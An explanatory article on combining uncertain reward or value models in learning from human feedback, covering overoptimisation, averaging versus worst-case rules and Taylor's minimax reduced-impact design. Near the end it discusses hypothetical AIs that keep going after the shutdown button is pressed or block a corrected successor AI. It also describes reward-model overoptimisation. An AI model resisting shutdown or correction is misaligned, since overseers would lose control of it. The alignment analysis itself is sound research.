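# Conservative aggregation of candidate value models in learning from human feedback

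## How feedback leaves several hypotheses about what people want

Learning from human feedback trains AI systems for tasks whose goal nobody can write down exactly. People judge samples of a system's behaviour, a learning algorithm infers from the judgements what people want, and further training shapes the system to fit that inference. The inference is uncertain because feedback is noisy and scarce compared with the range of things a system might do. Several hypotheses about what people want usually remain plausible, and an action that scores well under one may be disastrous under another. Conservative aggregation combines these hypotheses cautiously before the system acts, so that a high score under just one of them is not enough to justify an action.

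A value model is a hypothesis about what people want, written as a function that scores each outcome or response. A reward model is a value model learned from human judgements, usually a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Most feedback on language models consists of pairwise comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of chatbots. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The user preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

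The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparisons. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person choosing y₁ over y₂ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Suppose the Ramaphosa answer scores 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82, and people should choose the Ramaphosa answer roughly four times in five. Equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 0.82 because the formula depends only on the gap, so comparisons provide no information about absolute levels.

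Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximising the average logarithm of P. At the scores above, a recorded choice of the Ramaphosa answer gives a loss of 0.20 (minus the logarithm of 0.82) and a recorded choice of the Zuma answer gives a loss of 1.70, so surprising choices change the scores most. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI system described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking supplied 6 to 36 comparisons, and the reward-model dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

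### From a reward model to behaviour

The reward model then stands in for people, who could not possibly judge every response that training generates. The simplest way to use it is best-of-n: draw n responses from the language model and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the language model itself, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers normally add a charge for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model's behaviour before this optimisation. The quantity to maximise is then

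average reward − τ × KL(new policy ‖ reference policy)

where τ sets the size of the charge. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy makes its own responses than the reference policy did. A policy that produces only responses it has made ten times as likely has a divergence of ln 10, about 2.3, and with τ at 0.5 it pays 1.15 units of reward. Best-of-n involves no explicit penalty, but it moves the behaviour by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Researchers therefore use the divergence as a rough gauge of how hard either method has pushed.

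### Why the comparisons fit more than one value model

People do not answer consistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days with their earlier answers hidden, and they chose the same side 68% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when their original preference was strong and 58.6% when it was slight. The lower figure is not far above the 50% expected by chance, though it is based on only 29 comparisons. Ratings are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that one person rated the same chatbot reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

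With this much noise, it takes many judgements to rule out rival hypotheses. Suppose ten people compare two responses and six prefer the first. This result has a probability of 0.205 under a value model that rates the responses as equal and 0.200 under one that predicts 70% of people will prefer the first, so it barely helps to distinguish the two models.

Feedback also leaves open the cases that nobody judged. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. Yet when each picked the best of 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs chose different responses more than half the time. Some of those disagreements must be between responses of nearly equal quality, but the comparisons plainly left much about people's preferences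 undetermined.

More data would help with both problems, up to a point. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proved that several reward functions can fit even an infinite dataset, a condition known as partial identifiability. For example, if a person never errs when choosing between three outcomes, scores of 3, 2 and 0 predict the same choices as scores of 30, 2 and 0. But the two sets of scores favour different decisions when the choice is between the middle outcome for certain and an even gamble between the best and the worst. The middle outcome is worth 2 on both sets, while the gamble is worth 1.5 on the first and 15 on the second. If people make mistakes exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula describes, the frequency of those mistakes reveals the size of the gaps between scores, but this doesn't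 work if the formula is wrong about how people choose.

A change of environment adds to the uncertainty about what people want, particularly for an algorithm that infers rewards from what they do. Suppose an action led to outcome X or outcome Y equally often during training. A person's willingness to take it fits rewards of 1 and 1, but also rewards of 5 and −3, since both pairs average 1. If the action always leads to Y once the system is in use, it is worth either 1 or −3, and the old behaviour is consistent with both. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever actions have different effects in the new environment, the learned reward can be practically anything.

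### A posterior and an ensemble

One of two common ways to track the remaining hypotheses is to compute a posterior, which is the set of probabilities of the candidate value models given the feedback. Under Bayes' rule, each candidate's earlier probability is multiplied by the probability it gave to the person's choice, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) applies this rule to a finite list of candidate objectives after each comparison.

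Suppose three value models, V1, V2 and V3, start with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a person makes a choice to which they had given probabilities of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.375. Multiplying each model's starting probability by the probability it gave the choice produces 0.45, 0.225 and 0.075, which rescale to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. V3 predicted the choice badly and lost half its probability, but it remains a candidate.

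These probabilities describe uncertainty about one person's values, so at most one candidate is correct. When people disagree with each other, several value models can be correct at once, each for a different person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons amounts to combining their preferences by Borda count, a voting rule.

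A neural network has too many possible weight settings to list the probability of each, so Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) approximate the posterior distribution over them in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They find the best-fitting weights, measure how quickly the fit worsens around them, and center a bell curve of matching width there (the Laplace approximation). Each response then gets a score with a margin of uncertainty, which should be wider for responses unlike those in the training data.

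A cruder and more common representation is an ensemble of separately trained reward models, with the spread of their scores used as a proxy for uncertainty. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) typically trained five models on identical data with different random seeds, which changed the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. The procedure doesn't estimate how probable each model is, so users mostly weight them equally. The spread also reflects only the differences caused by the seeds, so it doesn't reveal a mistake that all five models share. Both representations are meant to capture ignorance about the score, which further comparisons can reduce, rather than labellers' inconsistency, which would remain.

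### Overconfidence and overoptimisation

Standard practice uses neither. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), most reward models give a single score and ignore the uncertainty that comes from limited feedback. This is overconfident inference, because it treats the feedback as though it had ruled out more hypotheses than it has. A posterior can also be overconfident if it is narrower than the evidence warrants.

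Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the classic demonstration of the harm from optimising against an imperfect reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they called the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against the proxies, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n with n as high as 60,000.

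The proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation. For best-of-n, the gold reward followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and beyond d = α/β the result is worse than no optimisation. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the decline. A KL penalty acted much like stopping early, in that it did not increase the gold reward at a given distance from the reference policy, although Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their settings. The gold model's labels contained no random errors, so careless labelling cannot explain the decline.

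Extreme optimisation produces absurd outputs. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model asked about a company that gives back to its community answered with a string of phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The proxy scored this answer at 7.1 and the gold model scored it at −0.9.

The cause is selection, because a search for the highest proxy score finds overrated responses as well as good ones. Gao and colleagues work through the case where the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, a response that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is, on average, only 2 points above average on the gold reward. True quality therefore still rises with the proxy score. For true quality to fall, the proxy's errors have to be worst among the responses that optimisation favours. For instance, a proxy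 may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true of its training examples but isn't true of very long answers.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a miniature of this. A model can give three outputs to a prompt, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare output is the worst of the three and has the highest score. Applying best-of-n to these figures reproduces the whole curve:

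| n | Average proxy score | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four draws, the selection mostly filters out mediocre output, but with a hundred, the rare output appears 87% of the time and is selected whenever it does.

Not every flawed proxy behaves like this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere ranks responses perfectly and does no harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found the pattern in methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

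Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the effect of the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and found that the best attainable gain in gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted their smallest proxies about as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but returns diminish steeply on either curve. The shape held when random noise flipped a third of the labels. Their theory also implies that the safe distance from the reference policy grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Large increases in feedback therefore postpone the problem only a little, which is a reason to look at how a system uses the uncertainty it has.

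### The running example

Suppose a system has reached the posterior worked out above and must choose among four actions. The scores are invented.

| Action | V1 (probability 0.6) | V2 (probability 0.3) | V3 (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | −20 |
| B | 7 | 5 | −4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| D (do nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A system that kept only the most probable value model would choose A without accounting for the −20. In the table, we assume that the three columns share a scale and a zero point, which comparisons alone do not guarantee. Even under this assumption, different rules for combining the columns select different options. A has the highest average, C has the best worst case, and B ranks first under some rules between averaging and worst-case selection, although it is not the top choice under any of the three value models.

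## The case for averaging and correcting the beliefs

The simplest way to combine value models is to maximise expected value. This rule multiplies each value model's score for an action by that model's probability, adds up the products and selects the action with the highest total. In the running example, action A gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × (−20) = 6.4. B gets 5.3, C gets 1.9 and doing nothing gets 0, so the rule selects A. Its defenders accept that averaging goes wrong when the probabilities are wrong, but they would correct the probabilities rather than change the rule.

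### Why average

The standard defence of averaging is a theorem about choosing between gambles, proved by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1947. It has four axioms. The agent can rank any two gambles (completeness), and its rankings never run in a circle (transitivity). If it ranks X above Y and Y above Z, some gamble that yields either X or Z is as good as Y (continuity). If it ranks X above Y, it still does when each has the same chance of being replaced by the same third option (independence). An agent satisfies all four if and only if it acts as though it gave every outcome a number and chose the gamble with the highest average. Grilo (2025), in *Maximising expected utility follows from self-evident premises?*, finds all four self-evident and so sees no way to reject the conclusion.

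Cautious rules tend to break the independence axiom. The worst-case rule ranks C above A, because C's lowest score is 1 and A's is −20. Suppose a fair coin now decides whether the system takes the action it picked or another action, W, which scores 0, 0 and 30. Picking A then gives average scores of 5, 4 and 5, while picking C gives 1, 1 and 15.5, so the worst-case rule ranks A above C. Yet the pick only matters if the coin lands against W, and then the system faces the same two options as before. Averaging ranks A above C with or without the coin toss.

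The theorem covers a single set of preferences. Extending it to several value models requires one more condition, that the system must follow any ranking all the models share. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that the system must then maximise a weighted sum of the models' scores. The posterior provides the weights if the scores share a scale.

Another common argument for the axioms is that an agent who breaks them can be exploited. For example, if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge it a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle indefinitely. *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, a peer-reviewed article on whether advanced AI will act like an expected-utility maximiser, sets out this argument and concludes that it fails. The case for averaging is safer if it rests on the appeal of the axioms themselves.

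On this view, severe losses need no special rule, because the average already reflects their size. If V3 scored A at −60, A's average would fall to 2.4, and B would be chosen instead. B overtakes A once V3's score for A drops below −31, and below −84 even doing nothing is better than A.

Changing the probabilities can also change which option averaging picks. Suppose a better model of how the person chooses shows that their choice had probability 0.6 under V1, 0.4 under V2 and 0.9 under V3, instead of the 0.9, 0.75 and 0.375 in the previous section. With the same starting probabilities, the posterior becomes 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and averaging picks B.

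| Action | Original average | Average if V3 scores A at −60 | Average with corrected probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 5.3 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| C | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| D (do nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The argument from size works only if scores measure how much is at stake, and training a reward model on comparisons does not ensure that they do. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that people reject 99.9% of the time scores 6.9 below the alternative, whether it is silly or dangerous. A gap of 20 would mean that people choose the worse response about once in 500 million comparisons. No dataset could establish a rate that low, so large negative scores have to come from another source of knowledge.

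### Goodhart effects as missing uncertainty

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become a worse guide once someone optimises for it. Overoptimising a reward model is an example. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) that averaging can cope with this problem if the objective includes all of the designers' knowledge and uncertainty. His example has 1,005 quantities that people might care about. An AI knows five that people do care about. It also knows that they care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. It has 1,000 units of resources to divide among the quantities, and each quantity rises with roughly the square root of the resources it receives.

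An AI that maximises the average of the five known quantities spends 200 on each, which raises them to about 14, and spends nothing on the thousand uncertain ones. If it instead maximises the expected average of all 105 quantities that matter, each uncertain quantity has a tenth of the weight of a known one, because only 100 of the thousand matter. With a square-root return, the best plan spreads about two thirds of the budget over the thousand. The AI still neglects any quantity that is expensive to raise, so Armstrong adds the assumption that human value is fragile and makes the objective the lowest of the 105 quantities. If 40 of the thousand cost forty times as much as the others, the chance that people care about none of those 40 is about 1.4%, so the AI raises all 1,005 quantities together. It is still averaging over hypotheses, and it is cautious because neglecting something important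 causes a heavy loss under each hypothesis.

Armstrong acknowledged that a real system would not start with a complete list of things people might care about, and would not always have information about whether people want more or less of something. His later post *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) shows why the second gap matters. If true value equals the proxy plus an error, and every error is as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel in the average. The AI then maximises the proxy just as it would if the proxy were certain to be correct. Uncertainty changes the AI's choice only if the designers know something about the direction in which the proxy fails.

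### How wrong models of human choice mislead inference

Correcting the probabilities mostly means correcting the assumed link between what people want and what they choose. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, duller pack that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

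Suppose the robot starts with even odds on two hypotheses, that the shopper wants value for money and that they like flashy packs. A purchase has a probability of 0.1 under the first and 0.9 under the second. One purchase moves the odds to 9 to 1 in favour of flashy packs, and five move them to 59,049 to 1. The shopper only ever saw one pack, so the purchases are not evidence for either hypothesis, and each one makes the robot more certain without making it more accurate.

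Freedman and colleagues simulated robots that were mistaken about which options a person had, using four small grid worlds. The robot watched the person's route, inferred a posterior over rewards and maximised the average reward, so this is a direct test of averaging with wrong beliefs. Most mistakes did no damage, and the median loss was zero for all five kinds. In the worst kind, the person had options that the robot didn't know about and lacked the best option that the robot thought they had. The mean loss there was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7, while the next-worst kind had a mean of 0.23. The person's choice could be the worst of the options that the robot considered, and the robot then inferred the opposite of the truth. Some kinds of mistake tended to make the robot overconfident and others underconfident, so spreading the probabilities more evenly would not fix them all.

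Comparisons of chatbot responses have a similar weakness, because people notice fluency and length more easily than a subtle error. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log odds of a choice as

η + β × (true gap in value)

where β is the attention that the comparison gets and η is any default tendency, such as a habit of picking the first answer. An even split may therefore mean that two responses are equally good or that nobody spotted the difference. The Bradley-Terry model treats both as a small gap.

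Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most people choose the better item in every pair, as Xing shows with a three-item example. Suppose people choose X over Y 52.5% of the time, X over Z 52.5% and Y over Z 62%, because Z's flaws stand out beside Y but not beside X. In 100 comparisons of each pair, X wins 105 times and Y about 110. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by total wins, so it puts Y first. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because they measure only the product of attention and the gap in value. Xing also found more circular preferences in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare language models, than sampling noise would explain. A single score per model can't represent such preferences. Uneven attention predicts this pattern, but disagreement between voters could also produce it.

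Better models of people can greatly improve what a robot learns from their behaviour. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and undue optimism. A robot that treated these people as merely noisy could end up with worse beliefs than if it had ignored their behaviour. It often did much better when it knew the type of bias, even without knowing its strength. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a far-sighted driver merged in the same way whatever speed they preferred, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing. A short-sighted driver who liked speed left the road to overtake, and a robot with the right model of this driver gave the true reward a probability of roughly 0.5, up from 0.25. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers another departure from the usual assumptions, in which people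 may still be learning while the system observes them.

No model of people will ever be perfect, so the case for correcting the beliefs depends on whether small modelling errors do only small harm. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved results in both directions. For any dataset of continuous actions, such as how hard someone presses a pedal, they can construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This person is unusually likely to take the exact actions in the dataset, but only if they have a particular reward. In one illustration, that reward makes actions in a tiny interval around the observed one a billion times more likely. The interval is too narrow to noticeably affect overall behaviour, but the observed action falls inside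 it and is therefore strong evidence for that reward, which the robot's model of the person doesn't take into account.

Hong and colleagues consider such people contrived, and they also proved a reassuring bound:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between real and modelled behaviour

Halving the modelling error halves the bound. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which means roughly that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this assumption. Still, in their grid worlds and in a game about landing a spacecraft, the inferred reward grew more accurate as the model of the person improved. This held for a policy trained to imitate ten human players, but the only thing to infer was the position of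 the landing pad, which is much simpler than inferring someone's values.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to Hong and colleagues' use of squared distance to measure error. By that measure, scores of (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are close together even though they rank two options in opposite orders, while (1, 0) and (100, 0) are far apart even though they rank them identically. Hong and colleagues' bound also assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which is false in most real problems. Using a distance that reflects how rewards rank behaviour, Skalse and Abate found that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. They also cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a learner cannot use one dataset to recover both a person's reward and how that person makes choices, even if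 it prefers simple explanations. Correcting the beliefs therefore requires knowledge about people from outside the feedback.

### Repairing beliefs when sources conflict

Contradictory evidence about what a person wants is one sign of a bad model of people. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A method that learns from language confidently infers that she prefers toast, while a method that learns from behaviour confidently infers that she prefers cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may eat cake in moments of weakness. In either case, at least one method relies on a poor assumption.

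The usual Bayesian approach multiplies the likelihoods from the two sources, which gives a bad answer here. Suppose the likelihood of Alice's words is 0.99 if she wants toast, 0.001 if cake and 0.04 if pasta, while the likelihoods of her behaviour are 0.001, 0.99 and 0.04. The products are 0.00099, 0.00099 and 0.0016. With equal prior probabilities, pasta becomes the leading hypothesis at 45%, although neither source favoured it.

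Krasheninnikov and colleagues would rather have the system retreat to a broader distribution over rewards, and maximise the average reward under it while learning more. They consider rewards that attach a weight to each feature of the world, and they want the distribution to meet four desiderata:

- If one source is right about some features and the other source is right about the rest, the distribution should include the correct combination.
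- It should include intermediate trade-offs. If Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually buys the cheapest, the system should not rule out a $2 flight of five hours when the extremes are $1 for nine hours and $9 for one.
- If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should lead to it too. Otherwise the system will be too unsure to do anything useful.
- The behaviours that the two sources favour should be about equally common, so that neither overwhelms the other.

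Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) builds on Inverse Reward Design, a method that treats a hand-written reward as evidence about the true one. It draws a number b between 0 and 1, then simulates a set of behaviours in which a fraction b come from an agent that pursues the first source's reward and the rest from an agent that pursues the second's. Finally, it uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, to find a single reward that would produce that mixture. Repeating these steps with new values of b gives a distribution over rewards.

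Every reward in this distribution leads to a blend of the two original behaviours. Krasheninnikov and colleagues proved that following any of them is therefore never worse, by the true reward, than following the worse of the two sources. This guarantee is weak if both sources are bad. MIRD meets the third and fourth desiderata but not the first two. A variant called MIRD-IF, which starts from every feature-by-feature combination of the two sources' weights, meets the first, second and fourth but only a weak version of the third.

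They tested MIRD and MIRD-IF in a toy kitchen where an agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but cannot undo any of these steps. One source gave cake a weight of 3, toast 0 and pasta 1, and the other swapped the weights for cake and toast. With MIRD, the agent made dough, which suits both sources. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour alone, because pasta would be the best dish if cake and toast both had a weight of 0. Which behaviour is better depends on how the sources went wrong, so the first and third desiderata conflict. Two simpler methods did worse. Adding the rewards together led the agent to make cake or toast straight away. Treating each source as the truth plus normally distributed noise made the agent too cautious. It would not bake a cake even when both sources favoured cake, because the method left about a 22% chance that cake was bad.

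These results don't isolate the effect of averaging, because the planner also penalised any action that would make some of the candidate rewards harder to achieve later. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used this planner because those that average over rewards while they learn were too slow and too limited for the test. The agent's tendency to avoid using up the flour therefore came from both the penalty and its broader beliefs.

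### Whether disagreement should affect the choice

Even with the right candidates, averaging uses only the mean reward. An action that scored 6.4 under all three value models would tie with A, whose scores range from 10 to −20. Likewise, a response that gets 5 from each of five reward models ties with one that gets 10 from four of them and −15 from the fifth. Critics object that this discards information about how much the models disagree, which an ensemble is meant to provide.

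Defenders reply that the spread should make no difference if the probabilities are right. Someone who prefers the certain 6.4 may think A's possible loss is worse than −20, in which case they should lower the score. Or they may distrust the probability of 0.1, in which case they should change that. A commenter on *On expected utility, part 2*, an essay defending expected utility, describes this kind of distrust. In an emergency, they might choose to save one person almost for certain over a 1% chance of saving 1,000, because the 1% could easily be wrong. When they imagined that the chance was known to be 1%, they found the gamble, which saves ten people on average, much easier to accept.

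Uncertainty about a score can also lower the mean itself. In the noisy-proxy case from Gao and colleagues, the noise made a response's expected lead over the average half of its scored lead. With three times the noise variance, it would be a quarter. A response that scores 4 points above average with the larger amount of noise then has an expected lead of 1, while one that scores 3 points above with the smaller amount has an expected lead of 1.5, so the response with the lower score is better in expectation. Ordinary inference already penalises the less reliable score, so averaging needs no extra allowance for caution.

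This works only if the system can accurately estimate how unreliable its scores are. Abram Demski argued in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) that a system can learn to correct errors it has met many times, but not errors in extreme cases it has rarely seen, and hard optimisation favours extreme cases. In the running example, raising V3's probability from 10% to 16% is enough for B to overtake A, if V1 stays twice as likely as V2. Demski also pointed out that Bayesian guarantees usually assume that one of the hypotheses is true. In Xing's example, no Bradley-Terry reward fits the choices, so a posterior over such rewards cannot converge on a correct one.

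Demski's other worry was that averaging gives only a weak incentive to hedge. A hypothesis with a probability below one half might get no consideration, because probabilities set the rate at which the system trades one hypothesis against another and don't guarantee any of them a share of the outcome. In an example from the discussion under the essay, people want either paperclips or staples, with even odds. Suppose the available material makes 100 paperclips, 100 staples or 45 hybrids that serve as both. Making only paperclips is worth 50 on average and making hybrids is worth 45, so an averaging system makes only one of the two products, with an even chance that people wanted the other.

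Armstrong replied that this depends on value rising in proportion to resources. If value grows with the square root of the number of objects, making 50 paperclips and 50 staples is worth about 7.1 under either hypothesis, while making 100 of one kind is worth 10 under one hypothesis and nothing under the other, an average of 5, so averaging hedges without any special rule. He agreed that the true values must be among the candidates, and proposed to ensure this by defining the candidates through a process that generates a very large set. The participants agreed that adding such information reduces Goodhart effects, but did not settle whether it can eliminate them.

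## The case for guarding against the worst plausible value model

Averaging works well only when the probabilities are roughly right, and a system often has no way to check them. The worst-case rule, also called maximin, does not use probabilities. For each action, it takes the lowest score any candidate value model gives, then selects the action whose lowest score is highest. In the running example, the lowest scores are −20 for A, −4 for B, 1 for C and 0 for doing nothing, so the rule selects C. With an ensemble of language reward models, the rule rates each response by the lowest score any of them gives.

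The rule is attractive because it guarantees a minimum true score if one of the three value models is correct. C would then score at least 1, and no other action guarantees as much. This holds regardless of V3's probability, so the rule does not neglect a hypothesis for being unlikely, as Demski worried averaging would. If people want either paperclips or staples and there is material for 100 objects, the rule selects 50 of each, even if the odds favour paperclips by 9 to 1.

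The rule also doesn't require knowing how bad the bad outcomes are, which is very hard to measure by comparing responses. It picks C whether V3 scores A at −5 or −500.

However, if V1 is correct, as it most likely is, choosing C gets the system 2 when it could have had 10. Defenders of averaging would say that anyone who still prefers C should correct the scores or the probabilities instead of using the worst-case rule. The rule makes most sense when nobody knows the correct figures.

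### Where the set of candidates ends

The guarantee covers only the candidates in the set, so designers have a reason to include as many as possible. But they can't include everything, because for any action there is some function that scores it at minus a million. They need a cutoff, such as a minimum probability, and the choice of action can depend heavily on that cutoff.

| Action | Lowest score with V1, V2 and V3 | Lowest score with V1 and V2 only |
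|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | 8 |
| B | −4 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 2 |
| D (do nothing) | 0 | 0 |

If the designers drop V3 as too improbable, the rule picks A, the riskiest action on the list. It never picks B, the compromise.

The rule uses a model's probability only to decide whether the model is in the set, so a small amount of evidence can change the system's choice by moving a model across the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 5%, so that V3 is in the set at its present 10%. The person then makes one more choice, which has probability 0.9 under both V1 and V2 and 0.375 under V3. By Bayes' rule, V3 falls to 4.4% and drops out, and the system switches from C to A. V3's forecast has not changed, and there is still roughly a one in 23 chance that A scores −20.

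### Setting the status quo at zero

Jessica Taylor developed the rule as a design for AI that has little impact on the world, in a post of 2 April 2015 that GreaterWrong, a website for reading the LessWrong forum, lists as *Minimax as an approach to reduced-impact AI*. The AI chooses the policy π that maximises

min over v in V of E[v(X) | O; π]

where V is the set of value models, X is the outcome, and O is a body of observations that the designers program into the AI. E stands for the expected score, so the AI still averages over what might happen. It takes the worst case only over what people might want.

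Taylor adjusts every value model so that shutting down immediately has an expected score of 0. The AI can always shut down, so it takes another action only if that action's expected score is at least 0 under every value model. In the running example, where doing nothing already scores 0, C is the only action that meets this test.

The observations in O prevent a kind of trade between possible worlds. A plan might gain 10 by V1 and lose 8 by V2 in one world, and do the reverse in another. An AI that gives the two worlds even odds expects a gain of 1 by both value models, so it goes ahead, although the plan is sure to lose 8 by one of them. People who already know which world they are in know which model that is. Taylor therefore wants the AI to have all the information its designers have, but admits that nobody could write down everything they remember. The expected score of the status quo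 is also hard to calculate, since it includes the chance that people will later build a better AI.

If V is too broad, the AI may have no acceptable option except shutting down. For example, if V contains both a value model and its exact opposite, any gain by one is a loss by the other. Adding the opposite of V1 to the running example gives C a score of −2 and makes D the best choice, so the AI does neither harm nor good.

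Caution of this sort need not prevent learning. In Taylor's toy case, there are two value models, v₁ and v₂, and three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Score under v₁ | Score under v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 5 |
| x₃ | 3 | 3 |

Without further evidence, the rule picks x₃, which guarantees 3. If the AI will first see a signal that points to the correct value model 75% of the time, following the signal has an expected score of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 whichever value model is correct, so the rule prefers that policy. The rule would prefer following any signal that is right more than 60% of the time. The AI needs to know how reliable the signal is under each value model, but it doesn't need prior probabilities for the value models.

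This conflicts with the earlier safeguard. If O already contains nearly everything the designers know, later observations may give the AI no new information about what people want. Taylor did not see how to restore learning without weakening the guarantee.

Taylor also considered giving the AI a main objective, u, restrained by the worst-case term. The AI would maximise ε × E[u] plus the worst-case score, where ε is a small number. If the AI can raise u by at most 100 above the status quo and ε is 0.01, it will never accept an expected loss of more than 1 according to any value model in the set. If a person pressed the shutdown button and the AI treated this as evidence that u is wrong, it would pursue u less but might not stop. It might already have lowered some value model's score, and it could next try to repair that loss. She thought this could be quite dangerous, because people would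 have to trust the AI's calculations just when they wanted to turn it off.

In *All of jimrandomh's Comments + Replies*, the reader jimrandomh raised a related problem. Suppose one value model in the set is mistaken, and the AI predicts that people will notice and build a new AI without it. The new AI is a loss according to the mistaken model, so the first AI has a reason to prevent it or to get the mistake built in again. Taylor replied that the zero point deals with this because the status quo already includes people designing later AIs. The first AI won't prevent the new one if doing so would make the outcome worse than the status quo by the new AI's values. She added that this protection fails if those values are not in the set.

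The reply rules out a net loss but not interference, since an AI that blocked the correction and made up for it with equal gains elsewhere would still satisfy every value model. jimrandomh also worried that a value model with much lower scores than the rest would take up all the AI's effort. Taylor conceded part of this. With a common zero, no value model starts out behind, but one that is hard to raise above zero will still attract more resources than the others.

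### Treating a written reward as evidence

Taylor left open where the set of candidates comes from. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) infers it from a reward function that a designer has written by hand. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't foresee that the robot might meet lava, so her reward function leaves it out, and a robot that takes the function literally drives straight through the lava.

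Alice tested her reward function on maps without lava. It produced good behaviour there, but one with a heavy lava penalty would have done the same, because the penalty would never have applied. Her reward function is therefore good evidence of how she values dirt and grass, but no evidence of how she values lava.

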